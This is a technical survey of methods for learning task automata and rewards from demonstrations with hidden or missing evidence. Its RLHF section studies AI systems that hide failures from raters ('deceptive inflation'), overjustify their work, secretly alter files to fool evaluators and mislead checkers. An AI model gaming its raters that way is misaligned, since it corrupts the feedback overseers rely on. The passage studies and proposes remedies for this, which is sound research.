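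The failure labels are right only if a random continuation nearly always fails. Zhan and colleagues argue that this holds for high-dimensional observations such as video, where most random sequences are nonsense. It doesn't hold when the observations come from a small set of labels. In the three-block task, cutting a run after block 1 and adding two random block labels gives nine possible continuations, two of which complete the task. The method would label both as failures. If one of those orders was missing from the demonstrations, nothing in the data would correct the false label.

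In a test with three known automata, the best version of LATMOS accepted all the familiar sequences. On sequences with transitions that were absent from training, its accuracy was 0.864, while an older method called ALERGIA scored 0. ALERGIA looks sequences up in a table and rejects those it cannot find, so for it to score 0, all of these sequences must have been valid. An automaton that accepts everything would score 1 on such a test. The result therefore shows that LATMOS tolerates unfamiliar sequences, but not that it can tell a harmless new transition from a harmful one. Zhan and colleagues also did not need the artificial failures in this experiment, because they had the true automata.

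They did use them with Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people doing tasks such as cooking and repairing bicycles. Accuracy in judging whether a sequence was correct ranged from 0.681 to 0.907, depending on the encoder. The sequences in the dataset are successful, so the failures in this test were presumably artificial too. A random jump is easier to detect than a plausible mistake. Zhan and colleagues show two almost identical frames, one of someone adding salt and the other of someone adding sugar. With one encoder, the summary raised accuracy in recognizing individual steps from images from 0.352 to 0.464, but with another that also used text, accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.626.

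In a third experiment, a robot in a small grid had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A planner guided by LATMOS often explored hardly any states outside the path it chose. This is good evidence that the model tracks progress through a task, but weaker evidence about forbidden actions.

### A detour as evidence

The methods so far use what the expert did but not what it could have done instead. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) recovers some of that missing information by using a model of how the expert plans. For example, if the expert doesn't take an easy route, that route may be forbidden.

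The example is an 8-by-8 grid with water, lava, drying and recharge tiles. The agent must reach a recharge tile and avoid lava. If it gets wet, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. It can move in four directions, and with probability 1/32 the wind pushes it down. In one demonstration, the agent goes straight to a recharge tile. In the other, it slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then heads for a recharge tile.

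The learner measures how well a candidate task explains a demonstration by its surprise,

h = −ln Pr(demonstration | candidate task),

where the probability comes from a soft expert that plans up to 15 steps ahead. This expert gets a value of 10 for a run that satisfies the candidate task and 0 for any other run.

A simplified case shows why the detour is informative. Suppose there is no wind and there are ten equally long ways to continue from the water to the recharge tile, two of which detour through a drying tile. If the task is only to avoid lava and recharge, all ten succeed and the expert takes each with probability 1/10, so the surprise of either detour is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the task also requires drying, the other eight ways fail and the expert almost never takes them. Each detour then has a probability of about 1/2, and its surprise falls to about 0.7. A successful run that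 takes a detour is therefore evidence that the other eight ways fail, even though nobody observed those failures.

### The search for a task

There are infinitely many automata, so the learner cannot compute the surprise of each. It looks for one with a low energy, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define as

U = size + θh.

Size is the length of the automaton's description, and θ sets the weight of surprise. In the experiments, θ is 1. The description lists only arrows that change the node, so an event without an arrow leaves the node unchanged. Adding an arrow is worthwhile only if it reduces surprise by more than it lengthens the description.

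The search starts with an empty list of runs labelled as successes or failures, then repeats three steps. It first picks a small automaton that agrees with the list. Then it computes how a soft expert would behave under that automaton and compares this behaviour with the demonstrations. Finally, it generates a run that diverges from a demonstration at some point and adds it to the list with the opposite of the label the automaton gives it.

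To choose where the run should leave the demonstration, the learner uses a gradient. Let Vₖ be the combined value of the alternatives that branch off at point k. The effect of Vₖ on the surprise is

∂h/∂Vₖ = Σ nᵢⱼ (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ),

where the sum covers every choice in the demonstrations that took the agent from point i to point j. The number nᵢⱼ counts how often the choice occurs, and pᵢₖ is the probability that the soft expert, starting from i, leaves the demonstrations at k. If the result is positive, the alternatives at k look too attractive, so the learner takes a run that branches off there and succeeds under the current automaton, and marks it as a failure. At the water tile, this run is the direct route to the recharge tile. If the result is negative, the learner takes a failing run and marks it as a success.

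Like LATMOS, this method invents failures, but it uses routes that the expert would probably have taken if the candidate task were right, rather than choosing at random. A wrong guess also does less harm, because the search sometimes rejects a new candidate and returns every ten rounds to one of the best lists found so far. The method can still go wrong if two actions have the same effect, because the learner may mark the alternative to the expert's last move as a failure even though it leads to the same successful ending. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating such actions as a single action until some candidate task gives them different values.

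### Results, unfinished runs and prior knowledge

The learner found the need to dry off in both experiments. In one, it received both demonstrations in full and no rules. In the other, it received only the wet agent's path, cut off before the recharge tile, along with the rules about lava and recharging.

The learner can use an unfinished path because the planner can assign a probability to the beginning of a run. Runs can also branch off at the end of the path, so the learner can conjecture that continuing to the recharge tile succeeds. By contrast, the probabilistic method of Baert and colleagues marks the last node of every demonstration as completed, so an unfinished run would add a false ending.

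With the two rules, the search found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. It took 353 seconds, against 820 for a search that listed automata in order of size. Without the rules, it took 542 seconds, against 617 for the other search. Its energy dropped sharply in round 15, when it found that one kind of tile, evidently lava, makes a run fail permanently.

The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly in what happens after the agent visits a tile that effectively ends the run in this grid. These differences hardly affect the expert's behaviour, and many of the competing automata had exactly the same energy.

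The learner relies heavily on prior knowledge even in the experiment without rules. It has the map, the effect of every action, the strength of the wind and the colour of every tile. It also assumes a soft expert with a particular level of competence, although the results were nearly the same when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set that level to a success rate of about 80 per cent. They also treated blank tiles as irrelevant and merged repeated colours, much as the patrol learner dropped repeated labels.

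The preference for short descriptions is a further assumption. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) repeats the grid experiment with tasks split into several smaller automata. This changes which tasks have short descriptions, and so biases the search towards tasks that are simple when split this way.

If the grid contained no lava, a rule against it would not change the expert's path, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge. The path would therefore provide no evidence of the rule. An arrow for lava would lengthen the description without reducing the surprise, so the search would leave it out, and the finished automaton would treat lava as harmless. Much the same would happen if the only lava were in a far corner that no sensible route came near.

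## Learning rewards when the observer's view is blocked

A wall, a passing person or an incomplete log can keep an observer from seeing part of what an expert did. This differs from evidence that is missing because the expert never acted in some situation, such as near lava. Recording for longer from the same position does not reveal what is hidden, but a learner can sometimes infer what probably happened. Its success depends on knowing that something is hidden and having a correct model of what that could be.

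### Guards in a partly hidden hallway

Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi introduced a test of this problem in 2015. Two robot guards patrol a hallway, and a third robot watches from a fixed point that overlooks only part of their route. The watcher has to reach a goal cell without being spotted, and each guard can see up to three cells ahead. It therefore needs to predict where the guards will be, including in the cells it cannot see, which it does by inferring the reward that would make them patrol as they do.

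Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the test and two ways of handling the hidden cells. In both, the reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s,a) = Σₖ θₖ φₖ(s,a),

where each φₖ is 1 or 0 and the learner has to find the weights θₖ. The patrol has six features. One is 1 if the guard moves to a new cell, and the others record which of five regions it is in. The learner looks for weights under which a simulated guard would show each feature as often as the real guards do. If several behaviours match, it takes the most random one, which is why the approach is called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

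A hidden step has features that the learner cannot count. Bogert and Doshi's first method ignores such steps, comparing the real and simulated guards only in the visible cells. A second method, which they published with two colleagues in 2016, averages over the ways the hidden steps could have gone. It replaces the count of feature k with an expected count,

φ̂ₖ = (1/N) Σ_Y Σ_Z Pr(Z|Y;θ) Σₜ γᵗ φₖ(sₜ,aₜ).

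Here Y is the visible part of one of the N recorded runs, and Z is one way of filling in the rest. The innermost sum counts feature k over the completed run, and Pr(Z|Y;θ) is the probability of that completion given what the observer saw. This probability depends on the weights θ, which the learner doesn't know yet. The learner therefore uses expectation-maximization, which starts with random weights, computes the expected counts, finds new weights that reproduce those counts, and repeats.

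### A run with the middle step hidden

Suppose a guard's run has three steps. The guard stands at an entrance in full view, then is out of sight in either a corridor or a storeroom, then reappears at the north or south door. From the corridor it comes out at the north door 80 per cent of the time, and from the storeroom it comes out at the south door 80 per cent of the time. The reward has one feature, being in the storeroom, with weight θ. Without discounting, a soft expert with λ = 1 enters the storeroom with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ).

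The watcher records 100 runs, of which 32 end at the north door and 68 at the south. What it infers depends on how it treats the middle step.

| Treatment of the hidden step | Inferred share of runs through the storeroom | Inferred weight θ |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen, so it did not happen | 0% | minus infinity |
| Ignore the step | 50% | 0 |
| Average over both possibilities | 80% | 1.39 |

The first learner counts no visits to the storeroom and infers that the guard avoids it no matter what. More runs only strengthen this inference. The second learner has no storeroom count to match, so it defaults to the most random behaviour, an even split.

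The third uses the doors. If it starts with an even split, a run that ends at the south door has an 80 per cent chance of having gone through the storeroom, and a run that ends at the north door has a 20 per cent chance. The expected share is

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608.

Repeating the calculation with 60.8 per cent as the new estimate gives 67.5 per cent, then 71.6, and the estimate settles at 80. This is correct, because a guard that uses the storeroom 80 per cent of the time comes out at the south door in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of runs.

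Averaging works here only because the doors carry information about the hidden step. If both routes led to each door equally often, every completion would have the probability that the learner had assumed, so a learner that started at 50 or 90 per cent would stay there. Every value of θ would fit the recordings, and the weight would be unidentifiable however many runs the watcher saw. Bogert and colleagues restart the procedure several times and keep the solution with the highest entropy. Here, their rule would pick the starting point closest to an even split, and the result would look like a finding that the guard is indifferent to the storeroom.

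The learner also needs the right model of the hidden part. If it believed that each route led to its usual door 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, it would infer that the guard uses the storeroom in 72.5 per cent of runs, which corresponds to a weight of 0.97. The learner could not detect the mistake from the recordings, because 72.5 per cent under the false model and 80 per cent under the true one both predict exactly 68 southern exits.

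### What the gap itself reveals

If particular places are hidden, failing to see the agent is evidence about where it is. In the errand example, a parked van blocks the view of the shop. An observer who knows this, and knows that the run began one step before the agent appeared at the postbox, can recover the missing label, because the agent would have been visible anywhere but the shop.

Gaps caused by a camera failure or a person walking past the camera are different. If the interruption is unrelated to what the agent is doing, the gap contains no information about the hidden step, and the learner has to rely on what came before and after. Confusing the two kinds of gap also biases the result. For example, a learner that attributes every missing frame to camera failure would overlook that the guard was in one of the hidden cells.

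### The price of averaging

The number of possible completions grows exponentially with the length of the gap, so the method usually samples them. Arora and colleagues ran the patrol with 30 per cent, 70 per cent and all of the guards' behaviour visible. The standard version, which recomputes everything from all the recordings, got the watcher to its goal unseen in at most 40 per cent of runs, largely because it often ran out of time before finding a reward. This happened in more than half of the runs when little of the behaviour was visible, and in 10 per cent when all of it was.

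Their own version updates the expected counts and weights after each new recording. It learned about equally well and up to four times faster, and the watcher succeeded in about 65 per cent of runs with a full view. These figures compare two ways of averaging, so they do not show how much better averaging is than ignoring the hidden steps, although the storeroom example shows why it can be better.

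### Sorting onions with an unreliable camera

A blocked view and a faulty one often occur together. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2021) describes a robot arm that learned to sort onions by watching a person. The person picked up an onion, inspected it for blemishes, and put it either back on the conveyor or in a bin. Other people sometimes walked in front of the camera. One such frame didn't show where the person was putting the onion, which was the choice the robot most needed to see.

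The 12 recorded demonstrations had an average of four hidden states each. Suresh and Doshi estimated the noise in the remaining observations at about 30 per cent. This noise arose because the image software assessed blemishes incorrectly in changing light and sometimes identified the wrong task state.

Noise of this kind produces false observations. Suppose the camera misjudges 30 per cent of the onions and the person sorts perfectly. The recordings then show 30 per cent of the onions going to the wrong place. A learner that trusted them would infer a sorter with only a mild preference for getting it right. To avoid this, Suresh and Doshi gave the learner the probability of each observation for every true state and action, and it summed over the true states as well as the hidden ones. It then looked for the weights that maximize

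Pr(θ) × Π_Y Σ_Z Pr(Y,Z|θ),

where Pr(θ) is a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before any data arrive.

They compared this with a later version of the expectation-maximization method, with the same noise model added. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions using what it had learned from each method.

| | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
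| Blemished onions left out | 7 | 9 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left out | 18 | 15 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that the robot binned. The new method sorted 41 of the 50 onions correctly, and the earlier one sorted 31 correctly. Each method was tested on only one batch, and the mixtures differed, with 30 blemished onions in one batch and 25 in the other. Still, the largest difference, in how many good onions the robot binned, is too big for the mixtures to explain.

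The new method was also more than ten times faster on this task. It probably doesn't get more information from the gaps than expectation-maximization does, because under the usual assumptions expectation-maximization also looks for the weights that make the visible parts of the runs most likely. But expectation-maximization can get stuck on a poor solution, and it doesn't use the prior. In a simulated forest where a drone watched a fugitive, both methods' errors grew as Suresh and Doshi hid more of the route, but the new method's grew more slowly.

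Both methods assume the observer knows which frames are missing. Suresh and Doshi call this realistic because a blocked frame is easy to detect. That is true when someone stands in front of a camera, but much less so when the observer is a person who doesn't know what they have missed.

### Raters who see only part of the work

People now teach many AI systems by judging their behaviour instead of demonstrating the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way to fine-tune language models, a person compares two runs and picks the better one. The learner infers a return function G, which gives the total reward of a whole run, and then trains the system to maximize it. The usual model of the choice is

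Pr(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

which is the soft expert again, now choosing between two runs, with β setting how consistent the choices are.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the rater sees only part of each run, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief B(run′|log) about what happened and judges the log by its expected return. Ordinary RLHF attributes that judgement to the run that really happened. If each run always produces the same log, it therefore learns

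G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′|log) G(run′),

which is how good the run looks. The learner may have a complete record and still make this mistake, because it was the rater who could not see.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, then either stops or tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can install CUDA normally or with error messages suppressed. The total return is 1 for stopping, 11 for a successful installation and −4 for a visible failure. A failure with the errors suppressed gets −5, because the rater dislikes concealment. This hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the driver installation.

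Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the rater thinks a log showing only the driver hides a failure half the time. The rater then values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure that the log shows. In a second case, the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and the rater thinks such a log hides a failure 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the average returns.

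| After the driver, the agent | Case 1: true | Case 1: apparent | Case 2: true | Case 2: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA normally, but RLHF trains it to suppress the errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes the rater overestimate its runs by more, on average, than the best policy does, and so looks better than the best policy. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

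In the second case, the agent should stop, because the installation will almost certainly fail. But a rater this suspicious mistakes stopping for a hidden failure, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt the installation in full view. This shows the rater that nothing is hidden, but it lowers the return by 3.5 units. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that a policy reduces the rater's underestimate of its work but lowers the true return.

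They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy preferred by RLHF has at least one of these two faults whenever it isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the rater.

Choosing a more suspicious or more trusting rater does not solve the problem. With these returns, the agent suppresses errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/6. Above that level, it behaves correctly if the installation succeeds more than a third of the time, but overjustifies if success is less likely. For the harder installation, no level of suspicion makes ordinary RLHF produce an agent that stops.

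The blocked view is also worse here than in the onion task, where a person who walks past the camera isn't trying to hide a sorting mistake. A system under training can move its failures into the part that the rater can't see, which makes the rater's belief outdated. In the first case, the rater assumed that half of the driver-only logs came from an agent that had stopped, but after training, all of them come from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues show that the bias would disappear if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, which they consider unrealistic.

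Experiments have produced similar failures. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only held itself in front of the ball, and raters watching the video thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré also cite two 2024 tests with language models. In one, by Denison and colleagues, a model secretly altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed a checklist was complete. In the other, by Wen and colleagues, models misled people who had too little time or skill to check answers and programs. These experiments show that feedback from a limited view can reward the wrong behaviour, but they do not test the remedy that follows.

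### What remains ambiguous with a correct model

If the learner knows what the rater saw and what the rater believed, it can attribute each judgement to the believed run instead of the real one. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons then determine the return function only up to a constant and a set of changes that they call the ambiguity. A change belongs to this set if two conditions hold:

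- It averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible log.
- It can come from a change in the rewards of individual states.

The CUDA task has such a change. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and both are worth 11. Suppose the rater considers the two equally likely. If a normal success were worth 10 and a success with errors suppressed were worth 12, the rater would still value the log at 11 and make the same choices. But in the first case above, the average return would now be 3 for installing normally and 3.5 for suppressing errors. The learner therefore cannot tell from those choices whether the true return function rewards concealment.

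Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity leaves the best policy itself in doubt.

The ambiguity can also disappear even when two runs share a log. In another example by Lang and colleagues, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. All other runs have their own logs, and comparing these logs reveals the value of stopping. The value of the silent success is then the only unknown in the shared log, and the rater's judgement of that log determines it. In the CUDA task, the shared log has two unknowns because neither kind of success appears in any other log.

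Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they gave to the learner. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases, two with CUDA and two with NumPy. The learner with the correct model of the rater chose the best policy in three. It failed in the first CUDA case, where it still suppressed the errors. The second CUDA case has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success there to luck. In a further example, they show that some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, so a learner with a correct model of the rater can still do harm if it relies on just one function that fits.

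### A vulnerability that the rater misses

People don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré use a simpler model of the rater, in which a belief is a list of features the rater thinks are present. Each feature has an unknown value, and the rater's judgement is the sum of the values of the features on the list.

In one example, a person rates four pieces of code. The relevant features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece is valid but contains a vulnerability that the rater misses. The other three contain no vulnerabilities. Together, the four pieces determine the values of the other three features.

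Suppose validity is worth 5 and a vulnerability −10. The rater misses the vulnerability and gives the piece 5, although it is really worth −5. A learner that can see the vulnerability and assumes the rater saw it too will wrongly conclude that vulnerabilities have a value of 0, since validity alone would earn the same rating. A learner that knows the rater missed it will conclude that none of the ratings provide information about the value of vulnerabilities, which could be −10, 0 or +10.

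As with the storeroom, treating something unseen as absent, or assuming that a rater saw something they did not, gives the learner a false observation, and more data of the same kind makes the learner surer of it. Treating what was unseen as unknown keeps the true reward among the candidates, but it also admits more candidates, some of which may be dangerous. Lang and Forré point out that a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the four ratings perfectly. The learner therefore needs another rule for choosing among the candidates, or evidence that eliminates the bad ones.

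A single extra rating is enough in this example. Suppose the rater also sees valid code, notices its vulnerability, and rates it −5. This is 10 lower than the rating they gave when they missed the vulnerability, so the learner can infer that a vulnerability lowers the reward by 10. It can then correct the earlier rating, even though the rater still believes the first piece of code was fine. A learner that assumed the rater saw everything would find the same features rated 5 in one case and −5 in the other. If it averaged the two ratings, it would estimate the penalty for a vulnerability as 5, half the true figure.

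Lang and Forré generalize this. The ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of feature lists that the rater believed in at some point. This requires that the rater sometimes notice each kind of fault that can occur. They needn't notice it every time, provided the learner knows when they did.

That proviso is hard to meet, because nobody knows exactly what a rater believes. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return function. Lang and Forré show that the learner can also use a broader model, as long as that model is free of ambiguity and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows.

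Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. If the rater lacks information but would understand it as well as the AI does, ordinary RLHF needs only a small change. While learning the reward, the AI model is given only what the rater saw, and it gets the full run later, when it scores new behaviour. If the rater sees everything but doesn't understand it, the AI model has to imitate the rater's blind spots. They propose prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and did not test it.

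## Household and locked-room tasks in which the learner sees the reward

Most of the learners so far had to infer the reward from an expert's actions or a rater's choices. A learner that sees the reward has an easier problem. It doesn't need an expert, because an agent can explore at random while the learner records the penalty for every mistake. Random exploration also supplies evidence that a careful expert's runs lack, such as what happens when the agent breaks the decorations.

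Visible rewards also let a learner separate success from failure, which the learner in the block task put into one node. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that sees at every step whether the task has ended and whether it has succeeded. Its automaton has one node for success and another for failure, so it cannot merge the two. Whenever the agent produces a run that the current automaton classifies wrongly, the learner looks for a new automaton, which is guaranteed to have the fewest nodes.

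But this learner revises its automaton only when a run contradicts it, and some runs that would contradict it cannot happen in a given building.

### Coffee, couch, television, stairs

Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, use a small household task. An agent in a 25-cell grid must collect coffee, bring it to a guest on a couch, turn on the television and climb the stairs, in that order. Some cells have a carpet, which doesn't affect the task. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it completes the whole sequence and nothing before that. The true task automaton has five nodes, one for each number of completed steps.

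The agent moves at random. The learner starts without a map and sees the agent's cell, the cell's label and the reward, but not the node.

Abate and colleagues treat this as a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between hidden states and each state produces an observation. Each hidden state pairs a cell with a node, and each observation consists of the cell and the reward. With 25 cells and five nodes, there are 125 hidden states.

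The learner estimates the probabilities of moving between pairs with the Baum-Welch algorithm, a form of the expectation-maximization method that the hallway watcher used to fill in hidden steps. It starts with a guess at the probabilities. From this guess and a whole recorded episode, it computes mᵢⱼ(t), the probability that the agent moved from pair i to pair j at step t, and mᵢ(t), the probability that it was in pair i at that step. It then makes a new estimate,

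P̂ᵢⱼ = Σₜ mᵢⱼ(t) / Σₜ mᵢ(t),

and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Later rewards provide information about earlier nodes. Two visits to the television may look identical when they happen, but only the one that follows the coffee delivery can lead straight on to a reward at the stairs.

Baum-Welch can settle on a poor solution, so the starting guess matters. Abate and colleagues first estimate only the map, which describes the ordinary moves between cells. They then make one copy of the map for each node and add a small probability of jumping between copies. The algorithm has to find where the jumps occur, for example from the first copy to the second when the agent enters the coffee cell. The user must choose the number of copies, but choosing too many only produces duplicates, which are easy to identify.

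The learner next turns the 125 pairs into a small diagram. It gives each arrow between pairs the label of the cell that the arrow enters. Several arrows out of one pair may have the same label, for example if the agent could move into either of two empty cells. In a task automaton, a node and a label determine the next node, so the pairs at the ends of these arrows must share a node, and the learner merges them. It repeats this until no pairs are left to merge. Abate and colleagues call the procedure Cone Lumping. In the worst case, its running time grows with the cube of the number of pairs, and 125 cubed is about two million. The standard method can require on the order of 2¹²⁵ steps, or about 4 × 10³⁷. Cone Lumping took 0.43 seconds on this task.

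### Steps that every run contains

As with the one-way street in the errand, the learner can recover only the arrows that some run in this house could trigger, even with unlimited exploration. Abate and colleagues call this part of the diagram the MDP-restricted automaton and prove that the learner may be unable to recover the rest even if it can see the nodes. For example, if the couch stood in an alcove behind the coffee machine, the restricted automaton would lack the arrow for visiting the guest empty-handed.

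The layout of the house can also make an irrelevant event look necessary. If a carpet covers every cell next to the stairs, every successful run crosses the carpet just before the end. The rewards would be the same if the designer required the agent to step on the carpet, so the learned automaton may contain an extra node for "on the carpet, stairs next". Abate and colleagues call this environmental bias. They show that it occurs in their own grid, where the agent cannot reach one label without first passing another. They conclude that it is impossible in general to verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment and the joint process.

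A last step tries to remove this bias by choosing, among the automata that fit, the one that needs the fewest labels. The learner tests whether each label is irrelevant at every node by merging the nodes that the label's arrows connect and checking that the smaller automaton still classifies every recorded run correctly. Merging "stairs next" with "on the carpet, stairs next" passes this check, so the carpet becomes a self-loop and drops out of the task.

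This is correct if the carpet has no effect, but the learner has no evidence of that. It assumes the agent would also have succeeded on a route without carpet, which nobody has seen it take. If the designer wanted the agent to wipe its feet before going upstairs, the recordings would be identical, and the same step would delete a real requirement. In a house with the carpet to one side, the agent would then climb the stairs with dirty feet and still count as successful.

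The test also treats each label as a whole. If the agent had to wipe its feet on a carpet at the front door before fetching the coffee, the carpet would matter at the first node. The learner could not make it irrelevant everywhere, so the automaton would also keep the unnecessary carpet step before the stairs. Abate and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest an extra check for labels that completely surround another label.

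### Nineteen hours for five nodes

Baum-Welch takes up nearly all of the running time. The last column provides a comparison with an older method by Biermann and Feldman that uses a constraint solver. Abate and colleagues ran this older method only on the smallest grid.

| Grid | Nodes | Episodes | Steps per episode | Time with Baum-Welch | Time with constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 275 | 34 | 26 s | 64 s |
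| 3 × 3 | 4 | 275 | 34 | 382 s | 18,188 s |
| 3 × 3 | 5 | 500 | 70 | 5,233 s | over 150,000 s |
| 4 × 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 80 | 38,025 s | not run |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 2,000 | 140 | 68,978 s | not run |

The largest task took about 19 hours. On the smallest grid, each extra node multiplied the time by about 14, although the five-node task also had more data.

Abate and colleagues chose the episode length so that the random agent completed the task in 20 to 50 per cent of episodes. This condition is demanding because a random agent would hardly ever complete a long task in a large building, and an episode without a reward provides little information about the later steps.

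They also gave the recordings from the smallest task to six existing implementations of automaton learning. Only the constraint solver found the three-node automaton. Two others returned a wrong automaton, two stopped with errors and one ran out of time. So even in a house with nine cells, seeing the rewards does not guarantee that a learner will find the correct automaton. The experiments measure speed and do not test how a learned automaton would perform in a second house, where a missing or extra carpet step would start to matter.

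### A reward machine without the key

The agent could ignore the carpet and still succeed because the carpet was unavoidable, but it has to fetch a key on purpose. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a building with a corridor and three rooms. One room contains a key, another contains a toilet and is locked until the agent has the key, and the third contains a sofa. The agent gets a reward of 1 for sitting on the sofa after it has reached the toilet. If it sits down earlier, the episode ends without a reward.

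The agent sees only which area it is in, so it needs memory to track whether it has the key and whether it has already been to the toilet.

The smallest reward machine that predicts every reward correctly has two nodes, one for before the agent reaches the toilet and one for afterwards. It has no node for the key, because the key only determines whether the agent can get through a door, and the reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached the toilet.

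Until it reached the toilet, an agent that used this machine as its memory could not tell in the corridor whether it had the key, because it would see "corridor" and be at the first node in both cases. It would never get the key if it always tried the locked door, and it would go back and forth forever if it always went to the key room.

The agent could choose at random instead. Suppose all the rooms open off the corridor, the agent starts there, and every move takes one step. With a full memory, the agent needs six steps: to the key, back, to the toilet, back, to the sofa, and sit. Now suppose the agent can't remember whether it has the key, and is r times as likely to try the door as to go to the key room. On average, it wastes r steps at the locked door before it fetches the key, and 2/r steps on unnecessary trips to the key room afterwards. The sum r + 2/r is smallest when r = √2, where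 it is about 2.8, so the agent takes at least 8.8 steps on average instead of six.

### A second machine for the environment

Wu and colleagues propose leaving the reward machine unchanged and adding a transition machine, which has the same kind of nodes and arrows but predicts what the agent will see next instead of the reward. For the locked room, two nodes are enough in each machine.

| Machine | Prediction at the first node | Event that changes the node | Prediction at the second node |
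|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | sitting on the sofa gives 0 | reaching the toilet | sitting on the sofa gives 1 |
| Transition machine | the door keeps the agent in the corridor | picking up the key | the door leads to the toilet |

The agent then bases its decisions on its area and both nodes. Wu and colleagues call a machine resolvent if it predicts correctly after every history the environment allows, and they look for the smallest resolvent machine of each kind.

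One algorithm learns both by first building a tree in which every recorded sequence of labels has its own node. It then merges two nodes unless the recordings show different results for the same observation and action, or merging them would force such a conflict further down the tree. Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the smallest resolvent machine if the recordings cover every node and transition and contain a conflict for every pair of histories that lead to different nodes.

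The order in which the learner builds the machines also matters. In a variant of the task, the agent gets the reward for entering the locked room, so trying the door from the corridor gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it. A learner that looked only at the rewards would add a node for the key to the reward machine, as if the designer cared about the key itself. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues learn the transition machine first and attach its node to every observation. This makes "corridor with the key" and "corridor without the key" different observations, so the reward machine doesn't need a separate node for the key.

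They compared the running time with that of Abate and colleagues' method and with an integer programming method by Hyde and Santos.

| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

The new method is more than a thousand times faster on the middle grid. However, it works only where every action has a fixed result, whereas the hidden Markov model allows for chance. If the agent sometimes slipped, a single slip could look like a conflict and keep two equivalent nodes separate.

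In a larger test, Wu and colleagues generated a random 25 by 25 grid governed by a transition machine with seven nodes and a reward machine with three. From 1,000 recordings, the learner found a transition machine with seven nodes and, according to the results table, a reward machine with two (the text gives three in one place). Two could be enough if the task ends at the third node, because no later reward would then distinguish that node. When the learner did not use the information from the transition machine, the reward machine it built had 218 nodes, and still had 15 with 10,000 recordings. An agent that used the two machines together learned the optimal policy for the grid.

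### The cookie task and perfect machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues had encountered the same problem in the cookie task, where the agent sees only the room it is in. Their one-node machine predicts every reward, but in the hallway connecting the rooms, the agent has to remember whether it has pressed the button and which room it has already searched for the cookie.

Their solution is a single machine that remembers everything relevant. They call a reward machine perfect if

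Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ),

where o stands for an observation, a for an action, r for a reward and u for a node. In other words, once the agent knows the current observation and node, the rest of its history doesn't help it predict what it will see next or what reward it will get. They prove that the best policy based on the observation and the node of a perfect machine is also the best policy overall. For the cookie task, the four-node machine, which keeps track of where the cookie can be, is perfect.

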